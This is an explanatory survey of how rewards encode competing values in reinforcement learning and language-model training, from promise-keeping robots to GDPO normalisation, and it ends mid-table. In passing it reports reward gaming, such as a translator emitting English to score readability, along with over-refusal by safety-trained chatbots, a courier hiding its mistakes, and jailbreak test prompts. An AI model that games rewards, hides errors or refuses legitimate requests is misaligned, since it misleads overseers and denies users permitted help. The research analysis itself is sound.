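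One extra bit of memory solves this case, but deciding what to record is harder, because the nurse may release the robot from its promise or may have obtained it by lying. According to Wu and Lin, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that an agent can't infer such norms from human behaviour unless each state contains enough of the relevant history. Wu and Lin reply that their method can update its records of human conduct, so that penalties disappear when a norm does. That handles norms that change over time, but it doesn't determine whether the robot has made a promise.

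Recording promises also creates new incentives. If the designer penalises broken promises and gives nothing for kept ones, the safest policy is never to promise anything. If each kept promise earns a bonus, the robot can collect bonuses by promising every nurse something it was going to do anyway. The designer has to decide what promises are for before setting the penalty or the bonus.

Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a standard philosophical case in which someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still matters, which is why the person owes the friend an apology. If a reward function adds 1,000 for saving the child and subtracts 5 for breaking the promise, the agent receives a single total of 995, which doesn't show that it broke the promise. A vector reward would keep the two values separate, and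 a state that recorded the broken promise could make an apology worthwhile.

### Acting for the right reason

Two people may both give money to a medical charity, one because patients are dying and the other because most of its doctors have brown eyes. Knoks and Slavkovik use this example to distinguish the right act from a response that "gets things right". If the reward is for donating, both people receive the same reward.

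The difference can matter in practice. Suppose the courier robot always takes the quiet corridor. It may have learned to avoid the sleeping patients in the other corridor, or to follow the blue floor in the quiet one. The reward is the same in both cases, and so is the behaviour until someone changes the floor. A consequentialist can accept this and still hold that motives matter only because they lead to good behaviour in new situations. On that view, testing the robot in more buildings would deal with the worry. But testing can't cover every building, and it doesn't give a patient's family an explanation of what the robot did.

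Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that a reward can represent reasons at all. There are usually several different kinds of reasons for and against an act, while a reward is a single number that the agent adds to other rewards. They conclude that designers should prefer systems that can explain an overall verdict by citing the considerations behind it.

Dargasz (2025) builds such a system in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may be in its way, and people who have fallen into the river will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot has default rules, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them. One rule is that if a person is in the water, the robot should rescue them, and another is that if a person is on the bridge, the robot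 should not push them off. A priority order determines which rule the robot follows when it can't follow both.

The robot learns these rules from a "moral judge", who might represent the people affected by the system. If the robot delivers its package while someone drowns, the judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that rule. This partly answers Abel and colleagues' complaint that designers of older rule-based systems had to encode every rule in advance. Other components carry out the obligations that the rules produce. A shield can stop the robot from pushing people, and reinforcement learning can teach it how to perform a rescue. Rewards are therefore still used to train the robot, but its obligations come from the rules.

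In Dargasz's first experiments, a prototype in a simulated bridge world learned reasons from a programmed judge's feedback and acted on the resulting obligations. This setup doesn't show how well the method works when judges disagree or give poor reasons. The rules also take little account of consequences and probabilities, a weakness Dargasz discusses. If rescue ranks above not pushing, the robot may knock someone off the bridge to reach a person in the river. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable because the robot reasoned correctly from its priorities. A consequentialist would first want to know how likely each person is to survive, and many deontologists would reject ranking rescue above not pushing.

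### Virtues as stable habits

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that a single reward hides trade-offs and invites agents to exploit it. They propose treating ethics as a matter of character, so a virtue such as honesty would be a tendency of the policy that persists when the rewards or the other agents change. A researcher could test for this by training an agent in a setting that rewards honesty, then changing the rewards to favour lying and measuring how long the agent stays honest.

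Their roadmap includes learning from imperfect role models, keeping separate rewards for separate values, and drawing on traditions such as Confucian and Persian ethics. It also includes an existing method, affinity-based reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and maximises

expected reward − λ × (squared distance from the template).

The distance is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's. Other researchers had earlier found that a larger λ made an agent choose the honest action more often in a simple role-playing game.

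How stable such a virtue is depends on λ. Suppose the template has the courier report its own mistakes 90% of the time, and hiding a mistake earns g more than reporting it. The best probability of reporting is then 0.9 − g/(2λ), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 5, the courier reports 80% of its mistakes when g is 1, 40% when g is 5, and none when g reaches 9. Its honesty declines gradually as g grows, and by choosing λ the designer has again decided how much extra reward is enough to make it stop reporting.

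Ghasemi and Crowley present no experiments and describe their proposals as a starting point. For requirements that must never be overridden, they suggest a hard filter that checks actions before a virtue-based or utilitarian policy applies. They also ask whether any of these methods avoids reducing all ethical guidance to a single number again, and say that if none does, the problem may be standard reinforcement learning itself.

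## Can the right trade-offs be learned from people?

Every method so far needs someone to supply a number, such as a weight for a woken patient, a limit on wakings or a credence in a moral theory. People often can't state such numbers, but they can do the job themselves or say which of two deliveries went better. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from what people do, and preference learning fits a reward to their choices between pairs of options.

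### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone acting in a Markov decision process and looks for a reward function under which those actions are best. The basic version assumes that the person is an expert whose policy is optimal for some unknown reward (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

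Suppose a night porter makes the courier's deliveries before the robot takes over, and always takes route C. If the porter treats one patient's sleep as worth k minutes, the program can infer only that k is at least 2, because otherwise route A would be better. No value of k fits a porter who always takes route B, so a program that assumes a weighted sum has to treat B as a mistake, even if the porter chose it because the ward needs its medicine within nine minutes.

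People are also inconsistent, so many methods assume noisy rationality, meaning that a person may choose any option but is more likely to choose a better one.

### Fitting a reward to choices

Preference learning usually makes the same assumption in the form of the Bradley–Terry formula. If options a and b have utilities u(a) and u(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

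With k = 2.5, routes A and C have returns of −11.5 and −10, a difference of 1.5, so a person should choose C with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. A program can run this calculation backwards. If ward staff choose C over A in 82% of comparisons, the difference in returns is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. That difference equals 3k − 6, so k is about 2.5.

A reward model does this on a larger scale. It is usually a neural network that scores each option, and training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. An agent then learns to get high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to train language models.

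The calculation of k assumes that a difference of one minute shifts people's choices by one unit. If the staff are more careful and each minute counts double, the same 82% implies a k of about 2.25. Comparing C with B can separate the two explanations, because staff with k = 2.5 and ordinary care would choose C 82% of the time, while the more careful staff with k = 2.25 would choose it 92% of the time.

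### Different rewards can fit the same data

Even unlimited data from people is usually consistent with many reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible for several kinds of data. They assumed a single environment and people who behave exactly as the learning method models them.

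| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| The complete set of optimal policies | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour | potential-based shaping; moving reward between possible next states without changing the average; any change to steps that never occur |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | potential-based shaping with the same potential in every start state; any change to steps that can't occur |
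| Comparisons without noise | at least the changes in the row above, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |

People's inconsistency is useful because how often they change their choice between two options indicates how far apart they value them, whereas perfectly consistent choices reveal only an order. Suppose everyone always prefers a 10-minute delivery that wakes nobody to a 4-minute delivery that wakes one patient. A penalty of k = 7 minutes per patient woken fits these choices, and so does k = 200. But to save those six minutes, the robot should accept up to an 86% chance of waking the patient if k = 7, and at most 3% if k = 200.

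This ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision. If the robot works in the same building as the porter did and only needs the best route there, it doesn't matter whether k is 2.1 or 200. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, though noiseless comparisons are not.

It matters much more when the environment changes. Suppose a door sticks one time in ten and the true reward doesn't depend on whether it opens. A learned reward that adds 1 when the door opens and subtracts 9 when it sticks changes the average by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the porter's behaviour can't rule it out. In a new building where the door sticks half the time, that average falls to −4, and the robot will make a detour of almost four minutes to avoid a harmless door. Comparisons of recorded episodes could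 expose this error, because some episodes would show the door sticking. Skalse and colleagues prove that for data such as observed behaviour, the learned reward may take any value for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. This result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state.

The observations also don't determine trade-offs that never come up in them. If no porter ever had to choose between waking one patient and taking a 90-minute detour, the robot's choice will depend on how the network happens to generalise. The learned utility in Craftax failed similarly on numbers of violations missing from its examples. Data from several buildings help. For example, a porter who makes a six-minute detour to spare three patients but refuses a 90-minute detour to spare one has a k between 2 and 90.

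### Values or mistakes?

More buildings don't help if the program doesn't know how rational the porter is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models behaviour as having two hidden causes, a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. The planner includes the person's habits, biases and false beliefs.

Suppose a porter who knows only routes A and C thinks a patient's sleep is worth 10 minutes, but takes route A on three nights out of four out of habit. A program that assumes noisy rationality sets 6 − 3k equal to ln 3 and estimates k at about 1.6. A robot trained on this value takes route A every night. Because the program treats the porter's habit as evidence of what the porter values, another year of the same behavior would only narrow its estimate around the wrong number.

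Without any assumption about the planner, every reward fits every policy, because for any policy there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an agent does without such an assumption, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss it could have caused.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But three very simple explanations are useless:

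- The person wants nothing and just follows this policy.
- The person gets a reward for each action they in fact take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these accounts takes little more code than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person's values and biases takes more code. There is also an account of about the same length as the realistic one in which the person wants the exact opposite but plans to get the reverse of what they want.

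This argument is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also accept that existing methods can work well on well-specified problems. In practice, people always limit which planners a program considers, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such limits normative assumptions. People make these assumptions all the time. If a porter wakes a patient and apologises, most of us conclude that the porter didn't want to wake anyone. That conclusion depends on an assumption about what apologies mean, which the program would have to get from a person.

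### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer's own reward function is also something a person did, and it may contain mistakes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat it as evidence of what the designer meant, in the setting the designer had in mind. They assume that the probability of a designer writing a particular reward is proportional to

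exp(β × average intended return of the behaviour it produces in the training setting).

The number β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this to calculate a probability for each possible intended reward. If two possible intended rewards would have led to the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives the robot little basis for choosing between them.

Suppose a designer tests the courier in a building without operating theatres, and the reward doesn't cover them. In the next building, a 4-minute route passes through a sterile corridor and a 9-minute route goes around it. The robot considers three rewards for entering the corridor, +20, 0 and −20, all of which fit the tests equally well. These average 0, so a robot that maximised the average reward would go through. The cautious robot compares the worst cases, −24 for going through and −9 for going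 around, and takes the longer route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small grid called Lavaland. The training map contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps were also 5% lava, which the written reward didn't penalise. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw measurements for each cell, with no label for lava, and the method still helped. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the familiar terrains. The literal robot suffered because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned using the classifier's labels, not the raw measurements.

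The researchers chose the written rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model of the designer fits real designers. The robot is also equally wary of good and bad surprises. With the same three numbers, the courier would refuse a new lift that everyone wanted it to use. Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary and can change which plan the robot chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results using the average conditions in training as the baseline, but they expect the best baseline to vary.

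They suggested that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions instead of just avoiding whatever is new. The program that proposes new environments for a designer to check takes a similar approach. According to *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), others extended the method to rewards from several sources.

### When people disagree

A reward model normally pools many people's choices and gives each option one score. Suppose 60% of a hospital's staff slightly prefer policy X to policy Y, while the other 40% strongly prefer Y.

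| Policy | Rating by 60% of staff | Rating by 40% of staff | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |

The comparisons favour X by 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives X a score about 0.41 higher than Y's. An agent that maximises this score always chooses X, even though Y has a much higher mean rating.

More comparisons would not help. At another hospital, 60% might rate X at 1 and Y at 0, while 40% rate X at 0.9 and Y at 1. The comparisons are again 60 to 40, but now X has the higher mean, 0.96 against 0.40. No program given only the comparisons can pick the option with the higher mean at both hospitals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove in general that comparisons can't always identify the option with the highest average utility. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects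 people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which badly hurts the few who need it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the model instead ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose 60% of staff rank the courier's routes A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

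| Route | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Route B comes first, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other routes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, although many people may see B as a sensible compromise. The effect of route C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C in the comparisons, A wins by 60 to 40, so whoever chooses the options can change the result. The majority can also make A win by falsely claiming to rank the routes A, C, B, which changes the averages for A, B and C to 60%, 40% and 50%.

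The analogy with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as people judge it. A ranking learned from pooled comparisons can still match the ranking by average utility, and it does so if the variation in people's ratings is random and follows the same pattern for every option.

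### Measuring disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide range suggests that people disagree, or that they judged the option by different standards. A cautious system can then rank options by a score near the bottom of the range, and Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 1st percentile.

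They tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot responses. In half the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to do something harmful. The jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful response higher. For ordinary prompts, helpfulness accuracy is how often a model gave the higher score to the response people judged more helpful.

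| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

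The best cautious model nearly halved the jailbreak rate but lost two percentage points of helpfulness accuracy. All of the gain came from caution, because without it both new models did worse than the standard one. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

The method can flag a disagreement, but it can't recover how strongly people feel, since it uses the same comparisons as any other method. Asking for ratings would help, because a model fitted to them by ordinary regression learns the average. But then one person's 0.9 has to mean the same as another's. The same problem of common units arises when comparing competing moral theories.

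### Learning each value separately

If the designer knows which values are in conflict, a program can learn a separate reward for each and then use people's answers only to set the weights. MORAL, an early example from Peschl and colleagues, uses inverse reinforcement learning to get one reward from each expert's demonstrations. It then shows a person pairs of episodes and uses their choice of the better one to update a probability distribution over the weights. It selects pairs where either choice would rule out many possible weights.

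In one test, an agent in a burning building had to rescue six people and spend time fighting the fire. The simulated person giving the preferences prioritised rescues. With 25 questions, the agent trained with MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on fighting the fire. An agent trained with an older method, which fits a single reward model to comparisons, saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 with 1,000 questions. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it also received 50 demonstrations and a hand-written reward for fighting the fire.

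In another test, two experts disagreed about whether to help people or clean floors, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then simulated a malicious person who always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because no mixture of the two experts' rewards favoured breaking them. This protection works only if every expert's reward is safe. All the answers in these tests came from programs, and the results were much less accurate when even 10% of the answers were random. MORAL also uses a weighted sum, so it can't learn a preference for route B. It also lets one person settle the trade-off for everyone.

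Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to represent the values of a whole group. They assume people roughly agree on what each value means but weigh them differently. For each pair of episodes, a person says which is better on each value and which is better overall. The program learns one shared reward for each value, sorts people into clusters with similar weights, and trains a policy for each cluster.

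In a simulated fire brigade with 15 members, whose values were professionalism and saving lives above all else, the learned clusters reproduced 96.8% of the members' overall preferences. A method that learned no clusters and instead assigned members to evenly spaced weights afterwards reached 92.2%. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and three values, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. The program's learned meaning of "comfort" in that task was less accurate, matching people's judgments only 75% of the time. The simulated people had weighted-sum preferences and a shared understanding of each value, so these tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true. Real staff may disagree about what a value means, such as what counts as disturbing a patient.

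Clustering people avoids the 60–40 problem when each group can have its own policy, as with personal assistants. But a hospital with one courier still has to decide which group's policy the courier follows.

### Are choices good evidence of values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using preferences as a stand-in for values at all. They argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated.

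A nurse may choose route C over route A because patients need sleep, or because she doesn't want to deal with complaints. The reward model receives the same data either way. If most of the staff like one ward better than another and prefer deliveries that serve it first, a perfectly accurate reward model will learn to favour that ward.

People who build reward models can fairly reply that choices can be evidence of values without defining them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already treat a written reward as evidence in this way, and a program could ignore choices that people would take back on reflection. Asking about each value separately also gets closer to people's reasons, but only for the values on the list. However, deciding which choices to ignore requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, so the objection is still partly right.

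Negotiated standards still leave trade-offs open. For example, "Deliver promptly and don't disturb patients" doesn't decide between routes A and C. If the negotiators disagree, they may have to vote, which brings back the problems of voting rules. But people in a negotiation can explain how much something matters to them. In the 60–40 case, the majority could say that they hardly mind Y, which the comparisons leave out.

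## How are competing values rewarded in training language models?

Developers usually want a chatbot to be both helpful (answering questions well) and harmless (not helping anyone do damage). These aims conflict when a curious reader and a criminal might ask for the same thing. For example, if a user asks how thieves break into modern cars, the model could give full instructions, describe the common methods in general terms, or refuse. In reward-based training, each response is usually one episode, and the model receives its reward at the end.

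### Early approaches, 2022 to 2024

The simplest early method was to fit a single reward model to a mix of comparisons, some favouring the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The mix then determines how much each value counts, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the balance as delicate. Models trained too hard on harmlessness refuse legitimate requests, and those trained too hard on helpfulness give away dangerous details.

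*Safe RLHF* (2023) kept the two values apart. The method trains a reward model r on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model c on judgements of harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the objective as the average of

r − λ(c − d),

where d is the highest average cost the developer allows and λ is a self-adjusting price like the one for the courier robot. The algorithm updates the language model and λ in turn, and divides the training signal by 1 + λ. If λ rises from 1 to 4, the share of helpfulness in that signal falls from a half to a fifth.

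Like the courier's limit on average wakings, this limit still allows an occasional very harmful response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including HC-RLHF, which requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

A third early approach addressed the quality of the judgements. Without precise instructions, human annotators can produce data that makes a model overly cautious or judgemental. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead wrote rules such as "refusals should not be judgmental" and had a language model grade responses against them. Their method reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared to 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. F1 combines two success rates and is low if either is low. Rewriting a rule when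 a developer changes the policy is also much cheaper than collecting new comparisons.

### Sums, constraints and products

Newer systems often give each response separate scores and then combine them. Let h be helpfulness and s be safety, both between 0 and 1. With a safety weight w, a weighted sum is (1 − w)h + ws, and a product is h × s. Here are some made-up scores for the question about car thieves:

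| Response | h | s | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With a safety weight of 0.25, the full instructions get the highest reward because their helpfulness makes up for a safety score of zero. Multiplying the two scores prevents this, because the reward is then zero.

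A weight of at least 0.5 would also stop a completely unsafe response from outscoring a completely safe one, because h can't exceed 1. But the unsafe response would still earn credit. At w = 0.5, the full instructions score 0.50, more than a mildly risky answer with h = 0.5 and s = 0.4, which scores 0.45. The product scores them 0 and 0.2.

If training instead constrains the average of 1 − s to at most 0.1, the most helpful model that meets this limit gives full instructions one time in ten and the overview otherwise, for an average helpfulness of 0.64.

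When neither score is near zero, multiplying them still lets a high score on one value make up for a lower score on the other. A response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 scores 0.63, more than the overview's 0.60. The product can also reward gambling on the graders' judgment. If graders rate the full instructions perfectly safe 65% of the time and completely unsafe otherwise, the average reward is 0.65, which is also higher than the overview's. And a safe but useless response scores zero, the same as a completely unsafe one.

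### Safe completions at OpenAI

Yuan and colleagues work at OpenAI, which used a product of this kind in training GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to its wording. For example, o3 gave detailed calculations when a user asked in neutral terms how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

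The new method, safe completion, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. The reward is

r = h × s.

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the safety policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A model can therefore still earn reward when it can't safely answer the question.

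Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. The version trained with the method was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of its safe responses rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale, general safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so more polite and informative refusals account for much of the gain. The same version did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

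They also asked people to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's internal policy.

| Comparison | Judged safe, old → new | Judged more helpful, old vs new |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different safety training | 87% → 90% | 30% vs 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% → 90% | 32% vs 56% |

The method also seems to make unsafe responses less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared to 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method.

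Even that experiment doesn't show that multiplying helpfulness and safety scores works better than adding them, because the two versions differed in their example answers as well as their rewards, and neither used a weighted sum. Yuan and colleagues say the method maximises helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, but the formula strictly enforces the policy only for responses that score zero on safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026), rather than replacing refusals, keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and tries to make the refusals more constructive.

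### Rubrics

A rubric divides quality into many small items, each with a weight, and a language model checks which of them a response meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubric rewards both for open-ended questions with no single right answer and as an addition to automatic checks of the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula:

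R = (weights of desired items met + weights of undesired items avoided) / (sum of all weights),

where the weights of undesired items count as positive.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. A good answer should tell them to call an ambulance (weight 5), explain possible causes (3) and be brief (1). It should not suggest waiting to see if the pain passes (2). An answer that says only "call an ambulance" scores (5 + 1 + 2)/11, about 0.73. An answer that meets all three desired items but also suggests waiting scores 9/11, about 0.82. The dangerous answer scores higher because explaining the causes has more weight than avoiding the bad advice. An empty response that fails every desired item still scores about 0.18 because it doesn't suggest waiting.

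Labels alone don't fix this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts items into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, and under its instructions, omitting an Essential item "invalidates the response". With a weighted sum, however, an answer in the example that never mentions an ambulance but does everything else right still scores 6/11, or about 0.55.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, adds a veto. Only desired items earn partial credit, and a confirmed pitfall removes the credit for both the rubric and the final answer. High scores on other items therefore can't make up for a pitfall, just as they can't offset a zero when scores are multiplied. The veto is only as reliable as the model that checks for pitfalls, and in V-Rubrics that model is given the response but not the image.

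### When normalisation hides the difference

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

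In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a problem with applying this formula to a sum of rewards. Suppose a response earns 1 for being correct and 1 for being short, and the model writes two responses. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response now meets both objectives, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. In this small case, training still pushes in the right direction, but with the wrong strength.

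One possible fix is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where models call external tools, the model learned to call tools but never learned the required output format.

Normalisation can also cancel the designer's choice of weight. Suppose an agent fails at a task in all four attempts, and the only reward that differs between attempts is a small bonus with a weight of 0.01. The weight multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula, so it cancels out, and the bonus has as much influence as it would with a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in groups where every attempt fails. On the hardest tasks, a bonus that the designer might intend as a harmless hint can become the main thing the agent learns from.

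### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them, with weights if the designer wants them. In the example with two responses, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. A second normalisation across the whole batch of prompts keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards.

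Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed separate normalisation slightly earlier, in *MO-GRPO*, because the reward that varies most tends to dominate a plain sum. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With separate normalisation, the figure was 68.8%.

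GDPO removes the effect of units in the same way as Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting and has a similar weakness, because how much each reward counts depends on its spread.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO to GRPO on several tasks. The results below are for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO (%) | Responses too long: untrained / GRPO / GDPO (%) |
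|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1 |

GDPO is better than GRPO in every row on both measures. But neither method made the models more accurate on AIME than before training, so GDPO's advantage here is that it shortened answers with less loss of accuracy. On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for one model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for another, averaged over five runs. GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few of the other mathematics tests, and the two methods had about equal pass rates when Liu and colleagues trained a coding model on three rewards, although they say that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

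They also found that changing a reward's weight may not have the expected effect when one objective is much easier than the other. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses were too long, and a clear change appeared only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. A wrong answer then earns 0, a correct but long one earns 1, and a correct and short one earns 2. With this rule, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, better than before training, although 12.3% of its responses were now too long. The rule works a bit like multiplying the two rewards, because brevity can't make up for a wrong answer.

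### Objections to separate normalisation

Separate normalisation doesn't preserve every distinction between objectives. Suppose a model writes three responses, two correct but long and one wrong but short. Liu and colleagues use a pattern like this to illustrate a benefit of GDPO, because the total reward is 1 for all three and the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. With GDPO, the separate advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for correctness, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for length. But they cancel exactly when added together, so the model learns nothing from this group under GDPO either.

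In other groups, GDPO can prioritise the wrong objective. Suppose the model writes 16 responses, of which 8 are correct and 15 are short, and the one long response is correct. In a plain sum, the long correct response ties with a short wrong one, since each earns 1. Under GDPO, before the batch normalisation, the long correct response gets −2.8 and a short wrong one gets −0.7. GDPO divides by the spread in the length reward, which is small because almost every response is short, so the one long response is penalised heavily.

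Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, make this criticism and propose reducing the weight of objectives that a model has nearly mastered. They multiply each weight by (1 − average score)^γ, where scores are between 0 and 1 and the designer chooses γ (which is not a discount factor here). With γ = 1 and the same averages across the batch, the correct response in the example gets about +0.25 and the other gets about −0.47. In tests on mathematics, their method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, although each result came from a single training run.

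This seems sensible for brevity but could be dangerous for safety. If 99% of responses are safe, the weight on safety falls to a hundredth of what the designer set, even if the remaining 1% are the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it has already learned.

Another group objects to the cancelling. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, argue that a response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another gives a muddled signal. Their strictest version simply drops such responses from training. They tested it with one reward for usefulness and one for harmlessness, using reward models to score the results:

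| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
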